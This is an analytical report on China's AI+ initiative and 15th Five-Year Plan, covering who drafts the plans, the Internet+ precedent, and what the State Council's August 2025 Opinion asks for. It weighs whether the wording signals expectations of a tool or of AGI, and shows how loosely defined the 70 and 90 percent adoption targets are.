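# China's AI+ initiative and 15th Five-Year Plan: do they show that leaders expect a tool rather than AGI?

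## Who writes China's plans, and where AI+ came from

The AI+ initiative is China's national programme to apply artificial intelligence (AI) across the economy, public services and government. The State Council, China's cabinet, set it out in August 2025, and in March 2026 the national legislature approved a Five-Year Plan for 2026–2030 that continues it. Both documents present AI mostly as an input to existing sectors. Leaders who plan for AI in mines, clinics and tax offices may expect a useful tool, but they could also expect much more and still plan this way, because China's ministries and budgets are organised by sector whatever the technology.

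### The terms of the question

The tool view is that AI will be a powerful technology that people and institutions direct and adopt sector by sector. A hospital acts on this view when it buys software to read X-rays but leaves the diagnosis to its doctors. The transformative view is that AI will match or exceed human ability in general, making it fundamentally different from earlier technologies. If that is right, the same hospital may one day not need doctors for any decision.

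Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that matches people across most cognitive tasks, such as a single system that could draft a contract, diagnose a patient and design a bridge about as well as today's professionals. Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds people across most such tasks. A superintelligent system would outperform every human in fields such as physics and military strategy, as chess programs have done in chess for years.

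Translators render the Chinese phrase *tongyong rengong zhineng* (通用人工智能) as either "artificial general intelligence" or "general-purpose AI". The phrase does not necessarily carry the connotations of the English "AGI", according to *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), from the newsletter AI Safety in China. An official who uses it may mean a model that handles many kinds of task but falls well short of human level.

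Diffusion is the spread of a technology into use across firms, households and government, as distinct from its invention. Singer (2025), in *China Wants to Integrate AI Into 90 Percent of Its Economy*, gives the example of mobile payments in China, where the core technology already worked by the mid-2010s and companies mainly needed capital to sign up users. A general-purpose technology improves many sectors and brings benefits as each one reorganises around it. Electricity is the standard example. Many factory owners first replaced the steam engine with an electric motor, and the larger gains came once they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory floor.

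Seeing AI as a tool is therefore compatible with very large hopes for it. In the China Daily article *Toward a smart economy*, Ma (2026) reads the premier's new goal of a "smart economy" as a signal that AI in China is moving beyond "tool empowerment" to become the foundation of industrial growth. Ma's description does not require AGI, since it fits a general-purpose technology like electricity, which also became a foundation of industrial growth.

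### Three kinds of document, and who stands behind each

A State Council opinion is an instruction from the cabinet, which the premier heads, to ministries and provincial governments. Ministries draft these opinions. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's planning ministry, led ten other ministries in drafting the 2015 Internet+ opinion, the forerunner of AI+, according to USITO's *NDRC and MIIT Provide Detail for 'Internet Plus' Action Plan* (2015). A State Council executive meeting then approved the text. The State Council's AI+ Opinion of August 2025 is the same type of document. Such opinions bind officials, though often loosely. The United States Studies Centre, an Australian research institute, notes that the AI+ Opinion leaves regions and institutions to act according to their own "specific conditions".

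An opinion is good evidence of what the cabinet wants done, but weaker evidence of what Xi Jinping, the Communist Party's general secretary, thinks. At the press briefing on Internet+, the NDRC's vice-chairman Lin Nianxiu told reporters that the Party's Central Committee and the State Council attached great importance to the subject, according to the transcript in the State Council's *Policy briefing* (2015). But he was presenting a document that his own ministry had helped to write, so he had a strong incentive to say so.

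The Central Committee's Recommendations come from much closer to the top of the leadership. They are the Party's guidance for a coming Five-Year Plan, and the latest set dates from 23 October 2025. *Explanation of the Recommendations of the Central Committee* (Xi, 2025) describes the drafting process. Xi headed the drafting group, and his deputies were Premier Li Qiang and three other members of the Political Bureau's Standing Committee, the innermost circle of the leadership. The Standing Committee met three times to review drafts, and the full Political Bureau met twice. The Recommendations are therefore the planning document most likely to convey the leaders' own priorities.

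Even so, many people contributed to the proposal. Central departments researched 35 topics for the drafting group, which later made 218 changes in response to 452 opinions on a draft sent out for comment on 4 August 2025. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, introduces its translation, *Proposal of the Central Committee of the Chinese Communist Party*, by describing the document as "highly authoritative" and as a long list of often unrelated priorities. Xi called it a document of "overall guidance" with mainly qualitative objectives, and left the necessary numbers to the next stage.

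That next stage is the Outline, the full text of the Five-Year Plan and the state's own document. The National People's Congress (NPC), China's legislature, approved the current one on 12 March 2026. On the same day it adopted a law on how the country makes such plans. According to Xinhua's *China adopts law on national development planning* (2026), the law formalises the existing process, in which the Central Committee makes recommendations, the State Council drafts the plan and the NPC approves it. Wei's *Law on National Development Plans* (2026) compares the law's successive drafts with the final version, whose articles show who controls the process. The planning ministry writes the Outline with other departments (Articles 7 and 15), and the draft goes to the Party centre and the State Council before it goes to the NPC (Article 16). Later adjustments also need the Party centre's consent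 before legislators may vote on them (Article 21).

The NPC's vote adds little because it was nearly unanimous. NPC Observer (2026), a website that follows the legislature, recorded 2,758 delegates in favour of the Outline, one against and two abstaining.

The Outline has the widest practical reach of the three kinds of document. Under the new law, every other government plan must follow it (Article 4), central government money goes first to its major tasks and projects (Article 27), and superiors consider its execution when they judge a region's or department's performance (Article 34). It is a less direct guide to the leaders' thinking than the Recommendations, because ministries supply so much of the detail. A passing clause in the Outline shows that the leaders allowed it, but not necessarily that they asked for it. If the clause also appears in the Recommendations, that is stronger evidence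 that they did.

### Internet+, the model for AI+

AI+ takes its name and much of its form from Internet+ (also "Internet Plus"). Premier Li Keqiang first presented Internet+ in March 2015, according to China Daily's *China unveils ‘Internet Plus’ action plan to fuel growth* (2015). The State Council's opinion followed on 1 July and is available in English as DigiChina's *State Council Guiding Opinions Concerning Vigorously Moving Forward the “Internet Plus” Plan* (2015). In it, the State Council asked every province and ministry to help combine the Internet with all areas of the economy and society, and to move it from consumption, where Chinese firms were already strong, into production.

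The opinion named eleven fields of action: start-ups, manufacturing, agriculture, energy, finance, public services, logistics, e-commerce, transport, environmental protection and AI. A bracket after each field listed the responsible ministries, with the lead ministry first. The Ministry of Agriculture led on farming, for instance, and the central bank led on finance. The requests were often concrete. Farms were to get sensors for soil and irrigation, and food was to become traceable "from field to table". Patients were to book appointments and look up test results on their phones.

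Internet+ had much vaguer objectives than AI+. The Internet was to become a major means of providing public services by 2018, and Internet+ was to be "an important driving force" for economic and social innovation by 2025. Neither objective included a percentage. The AI+ Opinion departs from the Internet+ model here by setting adoption targets of 70 percent by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030.

AI was the last of the eleven fields in the 2015 Internet+ plan. The State Council wanted computing clusters for deep learning (the training of large neural networks), databases of images and speech, and smarter home appliances, cars and robots. The plan treated AI as one of the things the Internet would improve. Ten years later, the AI+ initiative gave AI the Internet's role of improving other fields.

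At the 2015 briefing, Lin acknowledged that some traditional industries were resisting the Internet, that Internet companies did not fully understand those industries, and that rigid regulation kept newcomers out of some sectors. His remedies were lower barriers to entry, pilot projects, large projects funded by both central government money and private capital, and a body to coordinate the ministries. The guideline was to let enterprises play the major role.

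Singer describes the approach from the investors' perspective. The central government clearly signals demand, local governments and private capital fill in the gaps, and many ventures fail while some succeed. Much of the money was already there in the mid-2010s, when China's venture capital industry was creating an average of 238 new funds a year and state-backed funds carried investment into the interior. Singer credits this mix with dramatic results, such as the rise in Chinese AI start-ups' share of worldwide equity funding from 11 percent in 2016 to 48 percent in 2017. That rise shows how fast capital could move, but not how much of the movement Internet+ caused, since by Singer's own account the venture capital boom was under way before the programme redirected it.

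The State Council named the fields and the responsible ministries, and left firms to find out what worked. This method doesn't depend on a forecast of how capable the technology will become, so leaders could use it whether they see the technology as an ordinary tool or suspect it is something larger.

### When AI+ began

Sources disagree about when AI+ began. Singer puts the launch at the Central Economic Work Conference of December 2024, the annual meeting at which Party and government leaders set the next year's economic priorities. Others date it to the Government Work Report of March 2024, the premier's yearly address to the NPC, and the texts better support this earlier date.

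Premier Li Qiang delivered that report on 5 March 2024. In it the government promised to step up research on big data and AI and their application, launch an AI Plus initiative and build internationally competitive digital industry clusters, according to Global Times' *China to launch AI Plus initiative* (2024). Xinhua, the official news agency, published a separate one-sentence notice about the initiative the same day, *China to launch AI Plus initiative* (2024). Trivium China wrote in *Beijing teases new AI Plus initiative in Government Work Report* (2024) that it had not heard of the initiative before, and Center for Data Innovation's *What's Next After the Two Sessions for AI in China* (2024) called it "newly announced". A Chinese journal article, *“Artificial Intelligence +” Empowers the Development of New Quality Productive Forces*, also dates the term's first inclusion in a work report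 to 2024. A province or ministry may have used the label earlier, but this is its first appearance in a national document of such rank.

AI+ was already nine months old as a policy when the Central Economic Work Conference met in December. The conference readout, as translated in The East is Read's *Full text & Analysis of the Central Economic Work Conference*, includes a promise to "launch an 'AI+' initiative to foster future industries". Read alone, that looks like a first announcement. The state broadcaster CGTN (2024) also listed "AI+" as one of two new phrases in the conference's science and technology task, but it was new only to that task. France's economic service, DG Trésor, correctly traced the initiative back to the legislature's spring session in its note on the conference.

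The December conference added political weight to AI+. Xi attended and gave the main speech, and Li Qiang closed the conference with instructions for implementing it. The government's work report normally follows the conference's lead. *Report on the Work of the Government* (Li, 2024), for example, lists acting on the conference's guidelines among the government's duties for the year. But the phrase "AI+" appeared in the premier's report before it appeared in the conference readout. That order doesn't establish who came up with the phrase.

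The policy predates the "AI+" name. The State Council's 2017 plan for "new generation" AI already aimed to lead the world in AI by 2030, and the United States Studies Centre treats the AI+ Opinion as a continuation of that plan. *SOEs' AI push may transform industries* (Zhong, 2024) reports that in February 2024, two weeks before Li's report, the regulator of centrally owned state companies told them to build AI computing centres and make AI part of their overall planning.

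For more than a year after March 2024, the government gave little detail about AI+. The 2025 work report added some. Under its plans, as summarised in gov.cn's *Chinese robots show skills* (2025), the government would support wide use of large AI models and develop "intelligent terminals", meaning devices with built-in AI such as phones, computers, cars and robots. Detailed instructions came only with the AI+ Opinion that August. The draft Recommendations had gone out for comment 17 days before the date on the Opinion, so officials were working on the two texts at the same time.

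### The documents by date

- March 2015: Li Keqiang presents Internet+ in the Government Work Report.
- 1 July 2015: the State Council issues its Internet+ opinion (Document No. 40 of 2015).
- 2017: the State Council issues the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan.
- 5 March 2024: Li Qiang announces an "AI Plus" initiative in the Government Work Report.
- 11–12 December 2024: the Central Economic Work Conference takes up "AI+".
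- March 2025: the Government Work Report links AI+ to large models and intelligent terminals.
- 21 August 2025: date of the State Council's AI+ Opinion (Document No. 11 of 2025), which it publishes on 26 August.
- 23 October 2025: the Central Committee adopts its Recommendations for the 15th Five-Year Plan.
- 12 March 2026: the NPC approves the Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan.

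## What the August 2025 AI+ Opinion tells the country to do

The AI+ Opinion is only about nine pages long in Chinese. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards policy, dates its approval to 31 July 2025, three weeks before the date on the document. An NDRC official said in Economic Information Daily's *Six Priorities and Eight Foundational Support Capabilities Highlighted* (2025) that the Opinion was needed because views on AI's role diverged, supply did not match demand, and projects kept running into "last-mile" obstacles on the way to real use.

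The State Council's Opinion, *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025, title in CSET's translation), opens with a long sentence stating its purpose and then sets goals for 2027, 2030 and 2035. The 70 percent target for 2027 and the 90 percent target for 2030 apply to intelligent terminals and agents (AI systems that plan and carry out tasks with tools). By 2035, China should have "fully entered" a new stage of intelligent economy and society. The Opinion then lists six fields of action and eight supporting measures, followed by a paragraph on organisation.

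The State Council is vague about who should do this. Internet+ listed ministries for each field, but the AI+ Opinion names only the NDRC, as coordinator, and otherwise addresses "all regions and departments". Most of the Chinese sentences have no subject and start with a verb such as "accelerate", "promote" or "explore", so officials have to work out from each task whose job it is. The Opinion also mentions no sum of money.

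### Six fields

The Opinion puts science and technology first. The State Council wants large AI models built for science, open datasets that researchers can share, and AI upgrades to research facilities, so that discoveries happen faster and become products sooner. Most of this work falls to research institutes and to developers in biomanufacturing, quantum technology and 6G, which the Opinion singles out for joint work with AI. The State Council also wants philosophers and social scientists to work with AI in their research and study how it affects human judgement and ethics. Trivium China's *The AI Plus initiative* says science comes first because new discoveries can raise productivity in all the other fields.

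The Opinion tells manufacturers to use AI at every stage, from design and pilot testing to production and service, and to use it to match supply to demand along their supply chains. It calls for AI to speed up crop and animal breeding, and for machinery makers to supply farms with drones and robots that sense conditions and act on them. It also tells service firms to bring agents into software, finance, law, transport and logistics.

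The consumption field aims to give households more reasons to spend. The Opinion calls for AI assistants and companionship apps, as well as connected cars, AI phones, robots and wearables. Trivium China links this to a property crisis and an uncertain outlook for exports, which make China's growth depend more on household demand. New gadgets can sell at once, while scientific and industrial gains may take years to show. Pu Songtao of the China Center for Information Industry Development, a research institute, told Economic Information Daily that the first fields to reach large scale would be household consumption, mainly through information services, and industry, mainly through industrial robots.

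The livelihoods field covers work, schools and health. The State Council asks for skills training and some protection of employment. For schools, it wants AI learning partners and virtual teachers that adapt to each pupil. It also wants a good health assistant for every resident and AI-assisted diagnosis to make local clinics more capable. It asks for AI to provide "emotional comfort and companionship" and help care for old people and children.

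City governments and public agencies have the most to do in the field of governance. The Opinion tells them to offer services that identify what people need, plan ahead and handle the paperwork from start to finish. Liu Zhi, who directs the AI unit at the State Information Centre, a government research body, wrote in an official journal that people now search for a platform, but under AI+ the AI will find them (The Star, *China AI plan offers hope for robot companions and kids by 2035*, 2025). The field also includes public tendering, disaster warning, policing and the carbon market. It also covers "precise identification of information" online, which Trivium China takes to mean better censorship.

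Global cooperation differs from the other areas because it concerns foreign policy, not a domestic sector. The State Council promises open-source technology, help for countries of the Global South in building their own AI capacity, and support for the United Nations as the main channel for governing AI. The stated benefit is a narrower gap between countries. Zhou Min, a deputy director of the State Information Centre, added a national motive in an explainer that the NDRC published on 26 August, the day the Opinion came out, saying that China would gain more power to write the rules. Backer (2025) reproduces and translates the explainer in *Reflections on 石英, 智能社会”研究三题*.

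### Eight supporting measures

The measure on models is the most relevant to what leaders expect from AI. The State Council uses it to ask for work on basic theory, "multi-path technology exploration", new model architectures, and cheaper training and inference (running a trained model). It also wants models that handle complex tasks better and a system for assessing what models can do. But it does not say what level of ability Chinese models should reach, or by when.

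The 2017 New Generation plan was more specific and included technical goals as well as economic ones (DigiChina, *Full Translation*, 2017). By 2025, AI "with autonomous learning ability" was to achieve breakthroughs in many areas. By 2030, China was to make major breakthroughs in brain-inspired, autonomous and swarm intelligence and have a core AI industry worth more than 1 trillion yuan. The only percentages in the 2025 Opinion measure adoption.

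Trivium China reads the request for efficient training as a way around American chip controls, since a more efficient method needs fewer advanced chips. Mass adoption also requires cheap inference. Neither motive involves AGI, but a laboratory trying to build AGI would want the same research, because it could then train a stronger model on the chips it has. The call for many technical paths is just as hard to interpret. Officials may doubt that larger versions of today's models will lead to general intelligence and want to find out what will, or they may simply not want to bet on one design.

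The measure on computing power is the other one relevant to frontier models, the most capable models of the day. The State Council wants better Chinese AI chips and software to go with them. Trivium China points out that Nvidia's advantage over Chinese rivals such as Huawei rests as much on its programming tools as on its chips. The State Council also wants "ultra-large-scale" computing clusters. Developers need such clusters to train frontier models, but a country also needs enormous computing power to run ordinary models for hundreds of millions of users. The rest of the measure fits the second purpose better, because it is about making computing cheap, easy to use and available to all.

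The other six measures deal with the conditions for adoption:

- Data: build high-quality datasets with applications in mind, settle who owns data, and open up copyrighted material from publicly funded projects. Trivium China notes that firms and agencies now have little reason to share what they hold.
- Application environment: set up pilot bases where firms can test AI before using it widely, encourage companies that rent out models and agents, and tolerate some failed experiments.
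- Open source: let universities count contributions to open-source projects towards students' credits and teachers' achievements.
- Talent: teach AI at every level of education, and support firms that use shares and options to attract staff.
- Policy and regulation: provide long-term state and private capital, use government procurement, assess state investments in AI more carefully, and advance legislation.
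- Security: guard against opaque models, hallucinations and algorithmic bias, and build systems for monitoring and emergency response.

### One instruction followed through

The instruction on agents in services shows how the fields and the supporting measures should work together. It would cover, for example, a freight forwarder (a firm that arranges shipping for exporters) with ten clerks who process 500 shipments a day. The State Council lists logistics among the sectors for agents and says service firms should explore combinations of "unmanned and human-provided services".

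The forwarder is too small to build an agent, so it needs a supplier. The State Council wants specialist companies to offer "Agent as a Service", which would let the forwarder rent an agent by the month. The supplier needs shipping data and somewhere to test its product. Zhou's explainer, in Backer's translation, describes pilot bases where an industry's leading organisations join AI companies and research institutes to pool their data and solve shared problems, which makes testing cheaper for everyone.

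Once the agent works, it reads each order, fills in the customs forms and books cargo space, while the clerks check unusual cases. Suppose the same ten clerks now process 600 shipments a day and the agent's rental fee equals one clerk's pay. If the clerks were the firm's only cost before, its inputs have risen by 10 percent and its output by 20 percent, so it produces about 9 percent more per unit of input.

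Economists call this kind of gain a rise in total factor productivity, meaning growth that does not come from extra labour or capital. In Trivium China's example, a factory that produces more after going from 100 workers to 200 has grown by adding labour, but one that produces more with the same 100 workers, hours and machines has become more productive.

To get this gain, the forwarder needs only an agent that reliably handles routine paperwork, which is far short of AGI. But the State Council instructs firms to adopt agents and leaves open how capable those agents will be, so its wording could stay the same even if agents became able to do all ten clerks' work.

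### Language too large for an ordinary tool

Some of the Opinion's language describes changes much larger than better paperwork. In the opening sentence, the State Council says AI+ should "reshape humanity's paradigms of production and living", drive "revolutionary leaps" in productive forces and bring "profound transformations in the relations of production". It later mentions AI-native firms, AI-driven discovery "from zero to one", and a public safety system that includes people, digital humans and robots.

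In CSET's translation, the State Council calls for a safety system "encompassing natural persons, digital humans, and intelligent robots". Digital humans are computer-generated characters, such as virtual news presenters. The verb in the Chinese text, China's State Council's *国务院关于深入实施“人工智能+”行动的意见* (2025), is *mianxiang* (面向), "to face" or "to be oriented towards", so the system applies to robots as it applies to people and does not give them a role in running it. A quick reading of the English could suggest that machines will share in governing, and Trivium China admitted that it did not yet know what to make of the phrase. Caixin's *China’s ‘AI+’ Action Plan Aims for a Smart Economy* (2025), a commentary by the economist Li Chao, connects the clause with privacy, ethics and unclear liability. The neighbouring heading on "human-computer symbiosis" also sounds more dramatic than the section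 it introduces, which covers city infrastructure, rural access to AI and government paperwork.

An AI-native firm is one whose "underlying architectures and operational logic are based on AI". An AI-native insurer might use models to price every policy and settle ordinary claims, and employ people only for difficult cases. Geopolitechs' *China Releases “AI Plus” Policy* contrasts the AI+ era with that of Internet+, when the Didi app matched passengers with drivers but left the cars as they were. AI-native firms would change much more than Didi did, though factory owners set a precedent when they rearranged their plants around electric motors.

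The Opinion's call for discoveries "from zero to one" demands the most from the technology itself. Chinese officials use the phrase for original breakthroughs, and "from 1 to N" for developing and spreading them. The State Council wants AI to speed up major discoveries, using scientific models and shared data. A tool can do that, as a better microscope does. But in the essay quoted by The Star, Yi Chengqi, deputy director of the State Information Centre's AI unit, wrote that AI will discover new laws and even pose new questions, and will no longer only execute rules that humans set in advance. Such an AI would be closer to a scientist. The State Council's instruction is compatible with Yi's expectation but does not depend on it.

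### What the Marxist terms mean

In Marxist theory, productive forces are what a society produces with, which Marxism Research Network lists as labourers, the instruments they use and the objects they work on. Relations of production are the social arrangements around that work, such as who owns the machines, who gives the orders and how people divide the output. Marx argued that these relations must eventually change to suit new forces, and associated the hand-mill with feudal lords and the steam-mill with industrial capitalists. Read literally, the State Council's wording puts AI in the same class as steam power.

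Party leaders now use the terms more narrowly. CSIS's *Xi Jinping Emphasizes Accelerating the Development of New Qualitative Productive Forces* (2024) translates the official account of a Political Bureau study session in January 2024, where Xi said that relations of production must adapt to productive forces. He then listed reforms of the economic and science systems, including better markets and fewer barriers to the movement of data, capital and skilled people. The Opinion's measure on data ownership is a reform of this type. Zhou interprets the terms similarly in Backer, saying that new institutions should keep AI from worsening unequal development and spread its benefits to everyone, and neither Zhou nor Xi proposed a new class system.

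The Opinion promises to cultivate "new quality productive forces", Xi's term for growth that comes from innovation rather than from adding labour and capital. In the official definition, which China Daily (2024) quotes, these forces arise from "revolutionary breakthroughs in technology", better allocation of resources and the upgrading of industry. Their main feature is a large rise in total factor productivity, the same gain the freight forwarder made.

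China needs that gain because its workforce is shrinking. Trivium China reports that people over 60 make up about 22 percent of the population and will reach 32.5 percent by 2035, while leaders want average growth of at least 4.5 percent a year until then. AI is an obvious candidate for closing the gap. China Electronics News (2026) calls it an important engine of "new quality productive forces" because it can improve labourers, instruments and objects of labour. But the term is not specific to AI. Xi also applied it to clean energy and low-carbon manufacturing, and the CSIS account of the January session does not mention AI.

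### Stock phrases or a claim about AI?

Much of the Opinion's grand language resembles that of earlier policy documents. The State Council began its 2015 "Internet+" opinion, *国务院关于积极推进“互联网+”行动的指导意见*, by promising higher productivity and a "new form" of economic and social development, and called the Internet's spread an unstoppable tide of the times. Five years before ChatGPT, officials wrote in the 2017 plan that AI would bring "profound changes in human modes of production, lifestyle, and thinking" and a leap in social productivity (DigiChina translation). They also wrote that it would reconstruct production, distribution, exchange and consumption, which comes close to saying it would change the relations of production. The Opinion's explicit pairing of productive forces with relations of production follows the formula Xi used in 2024.

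Sheehan, in *China's Big AI Diffusion Plan is Here. Will it Work?*, says Chinese technology plans normally open with grandiose goals. These goals are meant to tell officials, companies and investors that a technology is now a priority, and readers who take every line literally will find such documents "strange and overwhelming". On this account, the Opinion's opening sentence shows how hard the State Council wants people to push, but very little about what it thinks AI will become.

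Still, officials and advisers describe AI as different in kind from the Internet. Zhou wrote that Internet+ brought "quantitative change" by connecting things, while AI+ brings "qualitative change" by letting machines analyse and decide on their own. According to the same explainer in Backer, AI will move from a "technological tool" to a "core engine" for reorganising industry. Zhang Yaqin, a professor at Tsinghua University, and Huo Fupeng, who runs an NDRC centre for innovation-driven development, wrote in the *People's Daily*, the Party's newspaper, that AI adds cognition to the Internet's connections (Zhang and Huo, 2025). They said this makes possible "knowledge application and creation". Nobody claimed in 2015 that the Internet could do these things. But Zhang and Huo also class both as general-purpose technologies, so they may mean only that AI is more powerful.

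He Zhe, a professor at the Central Party School, which trains senior officials, fully adopts the transformative view. According to The Star, in an essay for the same journal as Yi's, he expects AI to advance from narrow systems to AGI and then superintelligence, and to turn from an "auxiliary tool" into "an autonomous agent in production", so that people would no longer be the only producers. The essay shows that a scholar at a leading Party institution can interpret AI+ this way in public, but not that the State Council agrees, because it appeared after the Opinion, which contains no such forecast.

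Shi Ying, a professor at Northwest A&F University, draws the opposite conclusion about AI from the same programme. In an October 2025 article in the state newspaper *Guangming Daily*, also translated by Backer, Shi predicts explosive growth in productivity and says that the intelligent society will confirm Marx's predictions about communism. Despite these expectations, Shi insists that AI's nature as a tool "cannot" change, that humans will always give the commands, and that nobody should treat AI as a legal person.

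Shi's article makes it hard to infer the transformative view from the Opinion's wording. "Revolutionary leap" describes the size of an economic effect, whereas AGI is a level of machine ability, and a person can believe in one without the other. The wording is good evidence that the State Council regards AI as a more powerful general-purpose technology than the Internet, but weak evidence for anything beyond that.

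### No mention of AGI

The Chinese text published by China's State Council contains neither *tongyong rengong zhineng* (AGI) nor any term for superintelligence. Trivium China calls this a "glaring omission", and Sheehan adds that the document pays relatively little attention to frontier AI in general. Gong Ke, a Chinese professor, said on a panel transcribed in Geopolitechs' *A Davos Discussion on China’s “AI+” Policy* that the text doesn't mention AGI or chips, and that the government understands the importance of both but puts more emphasis on adoption. He was wrong about chips, which the text mentions in its measure on computing power.

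The Opinion doesn't mention AGI, but it does mention the metaverse, brain-computer interfaces and low-altitude flight, so the State Council was not avoiding fashionable technologies. Trivium China recalls that Chinese officials adopted the word "metaverse" within a year of Mark Zuckerberg promoting it, which makes the omission of a far more prominent term less likely to be an oversight. A simpler explanation is that the Opinion is about adoption, and a hospital or a freight forwarder can adopt today's AI without any policy on AGI. Trivium China also notes that state-backed institutes work on frontier models outside this programme. Matthew Johnson, writing for the Jamestown Foundation, argues that AGI is central to the strategy despite the omission.

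## What the 70 and 90 percent targets measure

China's State Council set numerical targets in the AI+ programme only for the spread of intelligent terminals and agents. It wants their penetration rate to exceed 70 percent by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. Its other goals for those years have no numbers. For instance, the core industries of the intelligent economy should be growing rapidly by 2027, and AI should play a clearly larger role in public governance. For 2035, the only goal is an "intelligent economy" and "smart society".

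A penetration rate is the number of adopters divided by the number of possible adopters. The State Council defined neither group, so China could be close to the 2030 target or far from the 2027 one, depending on how officials count.

### The Chinese wording

China's State Council used the same term for both the 2027 and 2030 targets, *pujilü* (普及率), an ordinary word for the share of a population that has something. CSET's translation renders it as "penetration rate" for 2027 and "adoption rate" for 2030, which could lead English readers to think officials meant to count devices at first and active use later.

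CSET's translators also dropped the phrase *deng yingyong* (等应用), roughly "and other such applications", which follows "terminals" and "agents" in the Chinese text. The newsletter Sinocism keeps it in its translation of the Opinion, State Council (2025), which reads "applications such as new-generation intelligent terminals and intelligent agents". *AI agents clock in at Chinese farms, factories, firms* (2026), an English-language report from the official news agency Xinhua, similarly introduces the two with "applications, including". Officials could therefore also count chatbots or the AI features in office software without departing from the text.

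The translators supplied the "and" between terminals and agents. The original has the comma used in Chinese between items in a list, so the grammar leaves open whether an adopter needs a terminal, an agent or both.

### Who counts as an adopter?

The targets could be percentages of everyone in China, of internet users only, or of firms, devices or sectors. The China Internet Network Information Center (CNNIC), which runs the official survey of internet use, counted 1.125 billion internet users at the end of 2025, or 80.1 percent of the population, according to Xinhua's *China's internet user base hits 1.125 billion as AI adoption surges* (2026). Ninety percent of the whole population would be about 1.26 billion people, which is more than the total number of internet users. Ninety percent of internet users would be about 1.01 billion people, or roughly 250 million fewer.

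If officials counted firms, a shop with three employees would count as much as a national bank, unless they weighted the figures by size. If they counted devices, the rate would depend on how quickly people replace their phones and cars.

The term "new-generation" terminal is also unclear. The State Council's examples range from connected cars to wearables, so it could include a watch that tracks sleep. Some terminals now come with an agent inside. In November 2026, Xinhua described a Nubia phone whose owner asks for a car home at six. The agent works out the time and destination, opens a ride-hailing service, and picks the type of car and the route. Anyone who buys that phone acquires both a terminal and an agent, even if they never use the agent.

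Suppose that officials settle on a population of 1,000 users. Of these, 900 own an AI phone and 200 use an agent, and every agent user also owns such a phone. The rate then depends on how officials combine the two:

| Rule | Calculation | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Either a phone or an agent is enough | 900 of 1,000 | 90% |
| A user needs both | 200 of 1,000 | 20% |
| Officials average the two rates | (90% + 20%) ÷ 2 | 55% |

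Under the "either" rule, this population has passed the 2027 target and is one user short of exceeding 90 percent. Under the other two rules, it has not reached 70 percent. The results also depend on how much the two groups overlap. If 100 of the 200 agent users had no AI phone, the "either" rate would rise to 100 percent and the "both" rate would fall to 10 percent, even though the numbers of AI phone owners and agent users stayed the same. In the original example, phone ownership alone produces the 90 percent "either" rate, which would be the same if nobody used an agent.

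The targets also don't define how much use counts. A survey by the recruitment company Zhaopin and several academic partners, reported by Economic Information Daily in December 2026, found that 97.5 percent of workers surveyed used an AI tool at least once a week, but only 47.8 percent used one every day. The tools included chatbots and companies' internal systems as well as agents. If weekly use is enough, this group has already passed the 90 percent target for 2030, but if use has to be daily, it is well short of the 70 percent target for 2027. The newspaper also reported that 59.7 percent of firms used "digital employees" to some degree, but only 13.4 percent had formally added them to the staff and set them performance targets.

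### Official definitions since the Opinion

By early December 2026 no ministry appeared to have published a definition of the penetration rate or a method for calculating it, but officials had defined some of its parts. The industry and commerce ministries, the market regulator and other departments launched a series of national standards for AI terminals, GB/Z 177—2026. According to the China Center for Information Industry Development (赛迪研究院), a state research institute, the series defines what makes a terminal intelligent, sets grades and specifies how to test for them. A statistician could use these grades to decide which phones count, but someone would first have to choose the lowest qualifying grade and decide whether to count phones or their owners.

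Seven new national standards for agents cover how agents connect to each other. Chen Xi, a researcher at an NDRC institute, told Xinhua that an agent is a system that is built on a large model and can perceive, remember, decide, interact and act on its own. That description would be hard to apply in a census, because many chatbots now do some of these things.

Chinese planners do write precise tests of ability when they commission a product. *“揭榜挂帅”项目申报指南* is a call for bids from the national pilot base for AI on mobile devices in Dongguan, a southern manufacturing city. By the end of 2026, a winning AI phone system must interpret text, speech, images, video and sensor data together, and offer at least four intelligent functions that work across apps. The bidder must also supply at least 25 prototypes. The national targets include no such tests, so a phone that met the Dongguan conditions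 and a much simpler one could each add one to the national count.

The NDRC, which coordinates AI+, has promised a guide that will classify the situations in which people use AI. Wang Ruomeng, a deputy director of its innovation and high-technology department, announced the guide at a press conference on 3 November 2026, according to Yicai's *国家发改委：健全“人工智能+”政策体系* (2026). The guide could eventually help officials decide what counts as use, though Wang presented it as support for wider adoption, not as a statistical method.

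Chongqing, a municipality in the southwest, adopted the national target without a definition or a starting figure. Its AI plan of 31 July 2026, 重庆市人民政府's *重庆市“十五五”人工智能发展规划（2026—2030年）* (2026), has a table of 13 indicators. The eighth is the national one, worded almost identically and set at 90 percent for 2030, with a dash where the 2025 level should be. The city gave 2025 levels for nine of the other indicators, including its AI firms and computing power. It also classed the 90 percent as "expected". Only two indicators are "binding", and both concern the content that goes into and comes out of models.

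The planning commission's earlier draft, 重庆市发展和改革委员会's *重庆市“十五五”“人工智能+”发展规划（2026-2030年）*, had the same target and the same dash. The two versions also show how much a local count can depend on definitions. The draft put the number of AI enterprises in Chongqing in 2025 at 89, and the final plan put it at 392. The number of high-quality datasets fell from 340 in the draft to 85 in the final plan. Both versions describe the same year, so the city presumably changed what it was counting. A change in definitions would alter an adoption rate at least as easily. In the final plan, the city government promised to monitor key AI indicators "in line with national arrangements", which suggests that it is waiting for Beijing to supply a method.

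### How far AI had spread by late 2026

The best official figures are for people who use generative AI, meaning AI that produces text, images or other content. CNNIC has surveyed internet use since 1997 and publishes results twice a year, according to the preface to its *第 57 次中国互联网络发展状况统计报告* (2026). It counted 602 million generative AI users in December 2025, a rate of 42.8 percent. By the middle of 2026 it estimated more than 700 million, or over 50 percent, according to the state broadcaster's summary, *我国生成式人工智能用户规模突破7亿人！最新报告发布* (央视新闻, 2026).

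Dividing 602 million by 42.8 percent gives about 1.41 billion, so CNNIC used the whole population as its base. With internet users as the base, the mid-2026 rate would have been about 62 percent. If officials used CNNIC's measure for the AI+ target, China would be roughly on course for 2027. The rate rose by at least seven percentage points in the first half of 2026, and three more half-years at that pace would take it to about 72 percent. Reaching 90 percent would be harder, because a fifth of the population was still offline at the end of 2025.

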